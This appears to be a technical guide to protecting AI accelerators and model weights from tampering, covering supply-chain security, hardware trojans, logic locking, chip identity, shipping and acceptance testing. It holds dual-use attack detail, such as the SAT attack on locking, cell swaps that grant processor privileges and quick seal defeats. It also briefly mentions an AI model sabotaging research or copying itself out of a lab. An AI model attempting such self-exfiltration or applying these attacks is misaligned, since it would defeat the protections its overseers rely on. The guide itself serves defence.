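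After the 2008 audit, the department issued guidelines, created a two-day course and began a manual. GAO marked the recommendation for department-wide direction as implemented before the manual was finished. Slides from an October 2023 conference of the defence industry association NDIA show that several policies still had their own definitions of critical program information.

GAO's page *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, in a copy archived in December 2020, still called for better coordination and for measures of the programme's effectiveness. An AI developer can include a few such measures in its first plan, for example how long a hired attacker takes to defeat an enclosure, or what share of seals staff inspect on time.

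### Matching strength to the attacker

The projects that could not tell how much protection was enough lacked a shared scale. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), provides one for AI developers. It defines five classes of attacker by resources and skill, and five matching security levels.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
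| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed the ways an attacker could obtain model weights, asked experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method, and took a rough average of the answers. They then set benchmark security measures for each level. The scale is therefore based mostly on informed judgement. RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds on a continuum, not distinct groups.

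To use the scale, a developer decides which class of attacker would plausibly target an asset and starts from the matching level. Levels can differ between assets, so a laboratory might need SL5 for its most capable unreleased model and SL2 for a small model that sorts customer emails.

At the top of the scale, Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard assumes an attacker comparable to an operation of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker works for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. The standard is mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, where a stolen model could help a rival state build the next one.

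This attacker changes what counts as strong protection. They can buy many copies of the same accelerator and practise on them, so an enclosure that takes an inexperienced attacker a week to open may take this one an hour. They can also recruit an employee or compromise a supplier instead of breaking in. Thiergart and colleagues include another possible attacker, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. They treat the model as a kind of insider, but the first version of the standard has no measures specific to it.

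RAND's levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights and leave out the integrity of models, which is an important limitation for tamper protection. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same property when they limit how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. But altering a model requires no large transfer of data. The traffic-sign trojan and the *BadEngram* attack each altered only a tiny share of a model's parameters, so a laboratory with excellent defences against theft could still be vulnerable to a small malicious change.

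The SL5 standard covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. A developer working at a lower security level can use RAND's attacker classes but has to decide separately what each class could alter.

### The choices that drive the cost

Whether to prevent tampering or merely reveal it depends mainly on whether the organisation can undo the harm. It cannot undo the theft of secret weights, and a broken seal discovered a week later only confirms the loss. Those weights need tamper resistance, or detection with a response fast enough to erase the keys before the attacker obtains them. Alteration is often reversible, because staff who find a changed checkpoint before anyone uses it can restore a trusted copy. Evidence of tampering may then be enough, but the inspection has to come before use, since a car checked only monthly could misread a stop sign before anyone found the change.

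Protecting only the devices that hold keys and weights is usually better than protecting every device, because each protected device adds to the cost of sensors and inspections and to the number of false alarms. In the 2004 audit, one contractor estimated a recurring cost of $3,372 per weapon on top of the design work. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can keep the weights on fewer machines and let everyone else work through restricted interfaces. Thiergart and colleagues similarly run research experiments outside the Weight Enclaves.

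A narrow boundary is safe only if it includes everything that can control the protected devices. That means the management processors in each server, the machines that sign code and the equipment that stores spare keys. If any of these is outside the boundary, an attacker can use it to reach the devices inside.

An organisation also has to decide which protections to have built into its hardware and which to buy separately. Locks, seals, cages and shielded racks can be added later, but encryption between accelerators and protection around their memory usually have to be part of the design. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators currently depends on a TEE in the server's main processor, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to control its own memory isolation. A customer cannot meet this requirement by adding a separate product.

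Generic products can also fail when engineers add them to a system not designed for them. GAO's 2004 audit describes a project in which a generic protective coating made the system malfunction and a national laboratory's alternative melted key components. The contractor then developed a coating and other measures specifically for the system, and these worked. This is only one case, but it supports testing any add-on with the actual hardware before placing a large order.

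When the right protection is not available in time, the plan should specify a temporary substitute and an end date for it. One project in the same audit needed a technique that had been delayed from 2002 to 2006. In the meantime, US personnel locked the equipment in a guarded room whenever it was abroad. Officials acknowledged that this could be less reliable than anti-tamper technology. An AI laboratory can also use a guarded room, but the protection depends on the loyalty of the people with access to it.

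### When integrity checks are enough

Even the US military applies anti-tamper technology selectively. Its directive calls for cost-effective, risk-based protection, with anti-tamper "when warranted", and five of the 17 projects in the 2004 audit did not report any critical technologies. Other organisations have to set their own threshold for using it.

A full programme is probably disproportionate when three conditions hold. First, theft would do little harm because the weights are public or cheap to reproduce. Second, staff could detect an alteration and restore a good copy before the alteration did serious damage. Third, no plausible attacker would open the hardware, either because they would gain too little or because they have easier ways to attack.

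A company that runs an openly available model on rented servers to sort support tickets needs to know that it has the genuine model. RAND points out that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it, but this is true of secrecy, not integrity. The company can record hashes for the whole package, check them at each load, accept only signed updates and keep a clean copy elsewhere. These are SI-7 measures, and sensors in the server would add very little.

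A device needs physical protection if it uses the same kind of public model to steer a vehicle or control medical equipment. Stealing the weights is still harmless because they are free to download, but the device spends years in places where strangers can reach it, and an alteration could injure someone before anyone notices.

The written plan should therefore record any decision to rely on integrity checks, the reasons for it and who owns it. An unrecorded decision is hard to distinguish from the mistake in the 2008 audit, where staff assumed that ordinary information security already covered tampering. The owner should review the decision whenever the organisation adopts a more capable model, starts to hold secret weights or moves its hardware to a less secure place. An organisation whose system is rated High also has to justify removing SR-9 from its default controls.

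## Protecting the chip during design and manufacture

Nobody can patch an accelerator's circuits after it is made, so most of the protection has to come from the designer, the factory and the contracts that bind them.

### How an accelerator is made

The process begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip will do and which security features it will have. An insider can do harm at this step by leaving something out. If they drop memory encryption to save space, later inspections will find no malicious circuit because none was added.

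Engineers then describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. They write some of the code themselves and license the rest as finished blocks, such as circuits that control memory or link chips. An employee with access to the design files could add a trojan in a few lines of code, and a vendor could hide one in a licensed block, which customers often receive in a form they cannot easily read.

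Design software translates the chip's description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and arranges the gates into a layout. The layout is mostly made of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as inverting a signal. Anyone who can edit these files could swap one cell for another or add cells in an unused gap. Compromised design software could make the same changes without the engineers noticing.

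At tapeout, the designer sends the layout to the foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto silicon wafers. An attacker who intercepts the file, or a foundry employee who handles it, could still swap cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one person with access to the files could do this without help from others at the foundry. Someone who controls the manufacturing process could also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors without visibly changing the layout.

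After fabrication, other firms may test the chips and package them with their memory. A dishonest tester could let altered chips through, and a packaging firm could substitute one piece of silicon for another. The last step is provisioning, in which the manufacturer loads keys and settings. Anyone who copies a chip's key at this point can later impersonate the chip.

Experts consider the early steps more dangerous than the factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), rates the threat of trojans from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that integrates the blocks are all colluding. The rating falls to 8 if the manufacturer is not involved and to 6 if the designer is not. Designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never hit. The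 ratings only rank the combinations and do not measure how much worse one is than another.

*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presents the conclusions of a panel of 27 experts convened by the US Air Force's chief scientist. For the most advanced chips, the panel considered design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration the most vulnerable parts of the life cycle, and masks and wafers the least vulnerable. It also found that past protection had concentrated on masks and wafers. These rankings are expert judgements rather than counts of real attacks, but they suggest that a chip designer with a limited budget should secure its own offices first.

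### Checks before the design leaves the designer

The cheapest defences resemble those used for any valuable source code. Few people can change the design files, a second engineer reviews each change, and a log records who made it. Dorschel and colleagues put these procedures and a secure way to submit the layout to the foundry first in their list of priorities, because they reduce opportunities for tampering before anyone has to look for it.

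Engineers can also use equivalence-checking software to prove that the netlist does the same thing as the original description, and other tools to confirm that the layout matches the netlist. These checks expose a trojan added between two steps, but not one in the original description or in a licensed block, because every later version of the design also contains it.

Simulation can reveal such a trojan only if the test inputs trigger it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, random tests would need about 2⁶⁴ attempts on average to hit it, which would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second. Reviewers therefore also look for circuits that never become active during testing and ask what they are for. This works better when the customer's licence for a block includes readable source code.

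A digital signature on the layout lets the foundry confirm that it received the right file. The foundry then has to adjust the shapes in the file so that they print correctly, which ends the protection because the adjusted file no longer matches the signed hash.

### Hiding the design from those who make or copy it

#### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key. In a simple version, each added gate corrupts a signal unless its key bit has the right value. The designer or a trusted partner loads the key after fabrication, so a foundry that secretly makes extra chips cannot sell them as working parts. It is also harder for an attacker at the foundry to work out where a trojan would be useful.

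A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, too many to try one by one. Researchers found a much faster method that uses SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. To use it, an attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip that already contains the key.

Let C(x, k) be the output of the locked circuit for input x and key k. The attack then repeats three steps:

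1. The solver finds an input x and two possible keys, k₁ and k₂, for which C(x, k₁) ≠ C(x, k₂).
2. The attacker feeds x to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The solver discards every key that would have given a different output.

Each round eliminates at least one of the two keys and, in early locking schemes, usually many others. When the solver can no longer find an input for which two surviving keys produce different outputs, any surviving key will unlock the chip.

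Designers responded with schemes in which each round eliminates very few keys. But a wrong key then causes errors on very few inputs, so the chip works almost normally without the right one.

The SAT attack relies on the scan chain, test circuitry that exposes a chip's internal registers, so disabling the scan chain after testing helps. However, Rekhi and colleagues cite other attacks that need only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs. Experienced engineers at a foundry or test firm may not even need a working chip, because they can compare the locked design with similar ones they have seen before. The people who load the keys do not need an attack, because they already have access to the keys.

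Anyone can buy a working commercial accelerator, so its designer should treat locking as a way to delay a well-funded attacker. Locking also does not protect against a trojan that the designer's own employee inserts.

#### Camouflaging and split manufacturing

Camouflaging uses cells that look alike under a microscope but do different things, so that someone who photographs the chip cannot easily reconstruct the circuit. It protects against customers and thieves but not against the foundry, which has to know what each cell does to make it. Solver-based attacks work against camouflaging too, because the attacker can treat the unknown function of each cell as part of a key. Camouflaging also makes it harder for an inspector to find a trojan, so a designer has to decide whether copying or sabotage is the bigger worry.

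In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers. The first foundry never sees all the connections, which makes it harder to copy the design or to place a targeted trojan. But layout software tends to put connected cells close together, so the first foundry can guess many of the missing wires. The two foundries also need compatible processes and must move partly finished wafers between them without damage. For an AI accelerator, one of the few leading-edge foundries would still have to make the transistors.

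### Comparing finished chips with their design files

None of these measures shows whether the finished chip matches the design. One way to check is to dismantle a sample and photograph it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this approach on four chips made with successively newer processes that produce finer features (90, 65, 40 and 28 nm).

The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the design file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the design files afterwards instead. The analysts did not know what he had changed or where.

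Each altered file contained ten changes at random positions. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six the chip and the file showed different types of cell. The analysts found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. They found all 16 of the apparently added cells, with only 21 false alarms. Replaced cells accounted for the three missed changes and the other 496 false alarms. The table shows the results for replaced cells, alongside those of a later method that Dorschel and colleagues tested on the same images.

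| Chip generation | Cells examined | Puschner and colleagues: replacements found | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: replacements found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

A person can check a few hundred false alarms, so the method is practical for chips of this size, but it would be hard to scale up to an AI accelerator. The team needed about 36 hours to photograph just under 1 mm² of the 28 nm chip. A large accelerator has around 800 mm² of silicon, which would take one microscope more than three years at that rate. Several faster microscopes could shorten the work, but the finer features of a modern accelerator would lengthen it. The process also destroys the chip, so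 it can only provide evidence about a sample.

#### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues suspected that noisy images explained some of the misses at 28 nm and suggested using better microscopes and machine learning. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to test whether the cells themselves contributed to the misses.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type to remove noise. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match. For example, if two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75.

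The 28 nm library contained five pairs with a perfect score of 1, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so swapping one for the other inverts a signal in the circuit.

To show the consequences, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, an openly available processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, with no change to the wiring. Ordinary software could then read keys or bypass the checks on firmware. The researchers only simulated the processor, and this simple trojan would be noticed as soon as a program tried something it should not be allowed to do. Still, the result casts some doubt on the Air Force panel's view that changes at the mask stage would be extremely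 difficult to hide.

The remedy adds little overhead. Excluding the nine cell types in the five matching pairs from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. An attacker at the foundry can still use the excluded cells, but every cell in the genuine design looks different from its possible replacements, so a swap would be visible. The designer has to do this analysis only once for each library.

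It is less clear how well this applies to current accelerators, which use processes sold as 5 nm or smaller. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, but they examined only one library at 28 nm. They also assume that the attacker swaps standard cells. Finding changes to the chemistry of individual transistors requires more specialised imaging, which is expensive to apply to a whole chip.

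#### What machine learning can add

Machine learning can automate parts of the inspection. Dorschel and colleagues describe earlier systems that learn to identify cells and vias in microscope images. One team built protected training cells into the chip so that it could train the software without a trojan-free chip for comparison. Other researchers train models on netlists to flag suspicious groups of gates before fabrication. Researchers usually have to make the training data for these models themselves, and the models may be less able to detect trojans unlike those in the data.

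In 2023, the Bochum team thought that machine learning could probably find the three changes it had missed. Dorschel and colleagues found them in 2026 with conventional statistics, and an analyst can retrace each of their program's decisions. A trained model might improve on the weak result at 65 nm, where bright specks in the pictures resembled vias. But no model can distinguish two cells that produce the same picture, so designers should remove such lookalikes whatever software the inspectors use.

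### Giving each chip an identity

Locks and inspections are of limited use if a customer cannot tell a genuine chip from a substitute. Manufacturers therefore give each accelerator its own secret key, often by burning a pattern into e-fuses, tiny links that cannot be restored once broken. Weight Enclaves, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires accelerators to keep their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read, and describes keys embedded during manufacture as an unforgeable identity.

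A chip's private key can prove its identity only if nobody copied the key at the factory. If a provisioning station generates the keys and sends them to the chips, anyone who controls the station can keep copies. It is safer for the chip to generate its own private key and release only the matching public key, which the manufacturer then signs to vouch for the chip. The station still needs protection, because an insider could use it to get a fake chip's key signed. Comparing the number of signed identities with the number of good chips would expose some of this fraud. The manufacturer should also lock the test and debugging connections at this stage, since they can offer a way around the other protections.

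A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip generate the key from tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips instead of storing it. For example, when some kinds of memory switch on, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1, in a pattern that differs on every chip. The chip can turn this pattern into a key when it needs one, so an attacker who opens the chip while it is switched off finds no stored key.

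A few memory cells settle differently each time the chip powers up, especially as the temperature changes and the chip ages, so a PUF needs error correction. Attackers can also learn to predict the responses of some designs after observing enough of them. A PUF identifies a chip but reveals nothing about its circuits, so a chip with a trojan still has a valid fingerprint, and the factory will register it as normal.

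### Trusted foundries

The US government accredits its own chip suppliers to guard against untrustworthy factories. According to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called in 2003 for trusted access to chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program the following year.

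The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, runs the programme and accredits firms for each step from design to testing. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the most important military systems must use accredited suppliers for any chip designed or tailored for a specific military purpose. DMEA lists preventing tampering among the programme's aims.

Coleman's panel was more cautious about accreditation, concluding that a trusted foundry mainly keeps classified information from unauthorised people and offers no additional assurance by itself. The approach relies on staff with security clearances, and the panel thought it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that these staff have not subverted the process. A trusted foundry would therefore give an AI laboratory less protection against trojans than the name suggests.

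Most leading-edge AI accelerators could not be made at a DMEA-accredited foundry. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies have access only if they are working for the government. The accredited technology was also too old when the panel reported in August 2023. DMEA had accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process that March and had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. The Daily Upside's *Brightening Prospects for Intel’s Foundry Drive Stock Gains* reported in June 2026 that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can mass-produce the most advanced chips. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, whose orders are far larger than the low volumes the programme is meant to serve.

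The gap may be narrowing for government chips. Intel (2026) announced in July that it had completed a Pentagon programme to prototype chips on 18A, its leading-edge process. A follow-on programme, Secure Enclave, is meant to manufacture such chips in volume for the US government. The announcement does not mention DMEA accreditation. Commercial use is at an early stage. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that Intel signed its first outside customer for a version of 18A only in November.

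The Pentagon has also sought to use ordinary commercial foundries. The DoD Inspector General (2022) described plans to replace the trusted-foundry model for state-of-the-art custom chips with "quantifiable assurance", which relies on data from the manufacturing process. For example, an unexplained delay to one batch of wafers might mean someone had a chance to tamper with it. Coleman's panel objected to the name because assurance is a judgement that evidence can support but not reduce to a number. It considered the method promising but still a prototype, and recommended using it alongside trusted foundries.

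This approach suits AI accelerators better because it works best in modern, highly automated factories and does not require staff with security clearances. But it depends on the foundry being willing to share its data. A company that designs its own accelerators and orders them in large numbers could reasonably ask for batch histories, while one that buys finished servers would have to ask the chip designer to request them.

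### What a buyer can put in the contract

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI accelerator supply chain concentrated in a handful of companies, with Nvidia designing the chips and TSMC making them. A buyer's threat to switch suppliers is therefore not very convincing, and its best chance of influencing the product is to get involved before tapeout. After that, adding a missing circuit requires a new design, new masks and another wait for manufacturing.

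SA-4 is the control in NIST's catalogue that puts security requirements into purchase contracts. In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues use it to require six features in AI accelerators:

- a root of trust with an identity built into the hardware
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself
- encryption of the data that passes between accelerators
- checks that only authorised code runs
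- the ability to produce attestations
- tamper protection.

The contract should also give the buyer the right to test the features. Under the SL5 standard, laboratories should assess a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Passing shows that the features work, but a chip containing a trojan with a rare trigger would also pass.

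To reduce that risk, the buyer needs evidence about how the supplier works, including who can change the design files, how the layout reaches the foundry, whether the designer has excluded lookalike cells and where the private keys come from. The same terms should apply to subcontractors, because a block vendor or packaging firm could undo a careful chip designer's work.

Buyers cannot check a chip by image inspection without a design to compare it with, and chip designers are unlikely to give customers their layouts. Designers might agree to let an independent laboratory compare a few randomly chosen chips with the design files and report only the result. If the designer chooses the samples, the result provides little evidence about the chips that the buyer receives.

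A small buyer may get none of these terms. It can still compare the security features of existing products, or join other customers in asking for better ones. It can also repeat some of its work on accelerators from a second designer and investigate any differences that rounding does not explain. This would catch a trojan that alters a model's answers, but only if the repeated work includes the trigger.

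## Shipping hardware and checking it on arrival

A finished accelerator may pass through a server factory, a reseller and several freight depots before it reaches its rack, and someone could open, swap or divert it at any of them. Arrival is a good time to look for tampering because the machine does not yet hold any model weights and the buyer can still send it back. A workable procedure has seven steps:

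1. The manufacturer records each server's serial number and parts in a digitally signed list.
2. Factory staff pack the server, fit numbered seals, and send photographs of the seals to the buyer separately from the goods.
3. Everyone who takes custody of the crate signs for it and notes the time, the place and the state of the seals.
4. Receiving staff compare the crate, seals and serial numbers with these records before opening anything.
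5. They connect the server to an isolated network and check its parts against the signed list.
6. They inspect the hardware and test its electrical behaviour and security features, on every server or on a random sample.
7. They enter accepted servers in the inventory, escort them to the rack and lock away any that failed.

Steps 4 to 6 implement three NIST controls: SR-10 on inspection, SR-11 on counterfeits, and SR-5(2), which requires an assessment before the organisation accepts a product.

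### Custody records

A custody record shows who held a device and when, which is most useful after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. According to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, the company had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under a contract that banned resale. The serial numbers appeared in Chinese regulatory filings because a local firm had used the rack as collateral for a bank loan. Gigabyte knew whom to ask for an explanation, but its records and contract had not kept the rack in Malaysia.

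Records are less reliable when insiders take part in the fraud. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, in the dummy-server case, Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly put holds on shipments and began audits, but two of the accused allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. A consultant to the company has since pleaded guilty to his part in the scheme, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*. The staff who approve a delivery should therefore not report to the people who sell or order the goods. They also need proof of each device's identity that is harder to move than a sticker, such as a key inside the device.

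### Interception in transit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the best-documented interceptions. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA document that later leaked, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed hidden devices called beacon implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer. In one case, an implant contacted the agency after several months and gave it a way into the customer's network. The document ranks such operations among the most productive of the unit that ran them.

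The customer in that case evidently did not find the implant on arrival. The document gives too little detail to establish which inspection would have found it. *Customer Recommendations*, the response from the network equipment maker Cisco, notes that the document does not identify specific Cisco products or the techniques for intercepting and altering them.

Cisco also began shipping equipment to false addresses (Schneier, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, 2015). This makes it harder for interceptors to identify a particular customer's order, and an AI laboratory could do something similar by buying through an intermediary. The approach does not protect against someone who alters every device in a batch or learns the real destination from the buyer's emails.

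AI servers have also travelled with hidden devices inside. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes location trackers that US authorities used to catch smugglers. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources did not know who had installed them or where along the route. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. The trackers reveal only a server's location, but whoever hid them inside the servers had enough access to install a more harmful device.

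### Seals and the people who inspect them

Every seal needs a unique identifier, such as a serial number, so that an inspector can tell it from a replacement. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open the package and then restore or replace the seal without the inspector noticing.

Seals are usually easy to defeat. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, report tests of 244 kinds of seal at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. One person using low-tech methods could defeat the median seal in 43 seconds with $5 worth of tools and supplies. Working out a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes. More than half of the designs were in use for critical applications, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

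Expensive seals were hardly better. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between a seal's cost and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, with each extra dollar adding about a quarter of a second.

Experts also struggle to spot tampering. At a conference in 2006, 71 specialists examined packages that a student had used simple methods to tamper with. They did statistically no better than guessing.

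These figures come from a team whose job was to find weaknesses, and the seals are at least 16 years old. An attacker also needs time alone with the crate, which the 43 seconds do not include. Even so, an intact seal is not strong evidence that nobody has opened a crate.

Better procedures would help more than more expensive seals. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that simple changes to a seal or how it is used could often greatly improve it, but that users almost never made them. Johnston and Warner recommend hands-on training in the likely attacks, so that inspectors know what to look for. The buyer also has to protect unused seals, the list of serial numbers and discarded seals, because an attacker could use any of these to make a convincing replacement.

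Johnston and Warner also propose "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret and erase it when someone opens the container. An attacker can hide or repair the sign of tampering that an ordinary seal has to preserve, but cannot recreate the erased secret. The drawbacks include battery life, false alarms and the work of managing the secrets.

Devices that erase their own keys when attacked need extra care in transit. Some treat extreme cold as an attack, and an aircraft hold can reach −40°C, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Anderson's team bought cryptographic modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. A buyer can avoid some of these problems by specifying heated transport and loading its own keys only after delivery.

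### The disputed server implants

The best-known allegation of server tampering concerns manufacturing rather than shipping. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added a microchip not much bigger than a grain of rice to Super Micro motherboards. The Indian Express' *The big hack* reproduces the report, which alleged that the attack reached almost 30 US companies, including Amazon and Apple. Testers in Canada had supposedly found the chip in 2015 on servers that Amazon was checking before an acquisition.

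Amazon, Apple and Super Micro denied the claims in Bloomberg's article. Supermicro (2021) quotes the heads of US intelligence and homeland security at the time, who both said they had seen no supporting evidence. Super Micro also hired an outside firm, which examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. According to Fortune (2018), the sample included the types of board in the article and boards that the named companies had bought.

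None of this disproves the story. Super Micro paid for the audit and did not publish the report. ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration* notes that the US and British governments had backed the company's denials without an official investigation. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021. An extract in Schneier (2021), *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, cites 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and an FBI inquiry that began around 2012. The NSA said it could not confirm the new claims.

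Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the allegation remains unproven. The technique is still credible. A former NSA analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Supermicro tells customers it is looking for Chinese spy chips on motherboards* considered it entirely plausible but very expensive. A buyer that expects only criminals can reasonably give it low priority, but a laboratory that needs SL5 protection cannot.

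### Checking the parts against a signed list

NIST worked with several manufacturers on a way to confirm that a computer contains the parts its maker installed. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes checks based on a platform certificate, a signed file that the manufacturer creates at the factory. The certificate lists the machine's components and links them to the TPM, the machine's root of trust.

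The receiving team obtains the certificate, either from the machine or from the manufacturer's website, and verifies the signature. Software then reads the machine's actual components and compares them with the list. If everything matches, the team adds the machine to its inventory. Diamond and colleagues recommend doing this on a quarantine network, so that a compromised machine cannot reach anything important.

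Dell's tool for servers also guards against a copied certificate. Before comparing any parts, it uses a challenge to verify that the server's management processor holds a private key created during manufacture. A dummy server with the right sticker and a copy of the right certificate would fail this check because it lacks the key.

Diamond and colleagues ran the checks with the wrong component record and then with the wrong certificate, and validation correctly failed both times. They also changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring system detected the change. These tests show that the software detects a mismatch, but none used hardware skilfully altered to evade detection. Diamond and colleagues state that their work was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers.

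The method has two weaknesses. Software can list only the parts that report their identity, so it would probably miss an extra chip that doesn't. If someone alters the board before the factory creates the certificate, the manufacturer will unknowingly certify the altered version.

#### What to put in the order

Buyers have to ask for these features in advance. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) notes that the TPM is typically an add-on for servers and that some manufacturers also make the certificate optional. Resellers often add memory or other parts, which would make a machine fail the check even if no one had tampered with it, so the guide advises buyers to require a "delta" certificate from the reseller for each change.

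An AI developer should also specify that the certificate covers the accelerators, which are the most valuable parts of an AI server. Diamond and colleagues list processors, memory, drives and power supplies among the parts that Intel's checking tool reads, but they do not mention accelerators.

The NSA guide recommends a contract clause under which the buyer returns any failing machine as defective. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but a tampered machine is also evidence, so the contract should let the buyer keep it for investigation and still receive a replacement. SR-11 requires the organisation to report counterfeit parts, for example to the supplier or to CISA, the US cyber security agency.

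### Looking for what software cannot see

Finding a silent chip requires physical inspection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, but do not specify how many devices to inspect or how often each method detects a real alteration.

A visual inspection compares the board with photographs of a trusted one. It can reveal an added part, fresh solder or a missing screw, but a small implant is easy to overlook. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) points out that a server motherboard has hundreds of tiny components. A visual inspection would not reveal an implant hidden between the layers of the circuit board, so the buyer would need X-rays to find it. Routine X-rays of a board do not reveal a trojan in a chip's circuits.

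Electrical tests compare the delivered board's power use and signals with those of a trusted board. They can expose an implant that draws noticeable power or disturbs a connection, but a dormant implant may change the readings by less than the normal difference between two genuine boards.

Functional tests run known tasks on the hardware and check its speed, memory capacity and answers. They are good at exposing an old accelerator relabelled as a newer model, because it will be too slow or have too little memory. They don't detect hidden behaviour that the test tasks do not trigger.

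Most of these comparisons depend on a trustworthy reference. If the factory added the same implant to every board, a reference board from that factory will have it too, so the two will match. The manufacturer's design drawings are a better reference, if the buyer can get them. An older board from a different factory could be a substitute.

### SL5's sample test

The SL5 standard's three acceptance tests for accelerators come under SR-5(2). The standard lets the laboratory choose the methods, and the table gives one way to carry out each test.

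| Question | How a tester could check | What a pass cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does memory isolation block the host computer? | Put known data in protected memory and try to read it from the host with full administrator rights | Routes the tester did not try, or whether someone with physical access could read the memory |
| Does attestation give valid proofs? | Send a fresh random number, then check the signature and the reported software | A trojan in the circuit, a key that someone copied at the factory, or flaws in approved software |
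| Does the device reject unsigned firmware? | Offer it a harmless altered copy of the firmware, and another with an invalid signature | Malicious or careless code that the manufacturer itself signed |

A genuine, correctly configured accelerator that meets the standard should pass all of these tests, so a failure in any of them suggests that at least one of those conditions is not met. The tester should use the firmware and settings that the accelerator will have in service, because an accelerator that passes under other settings may fail under those.

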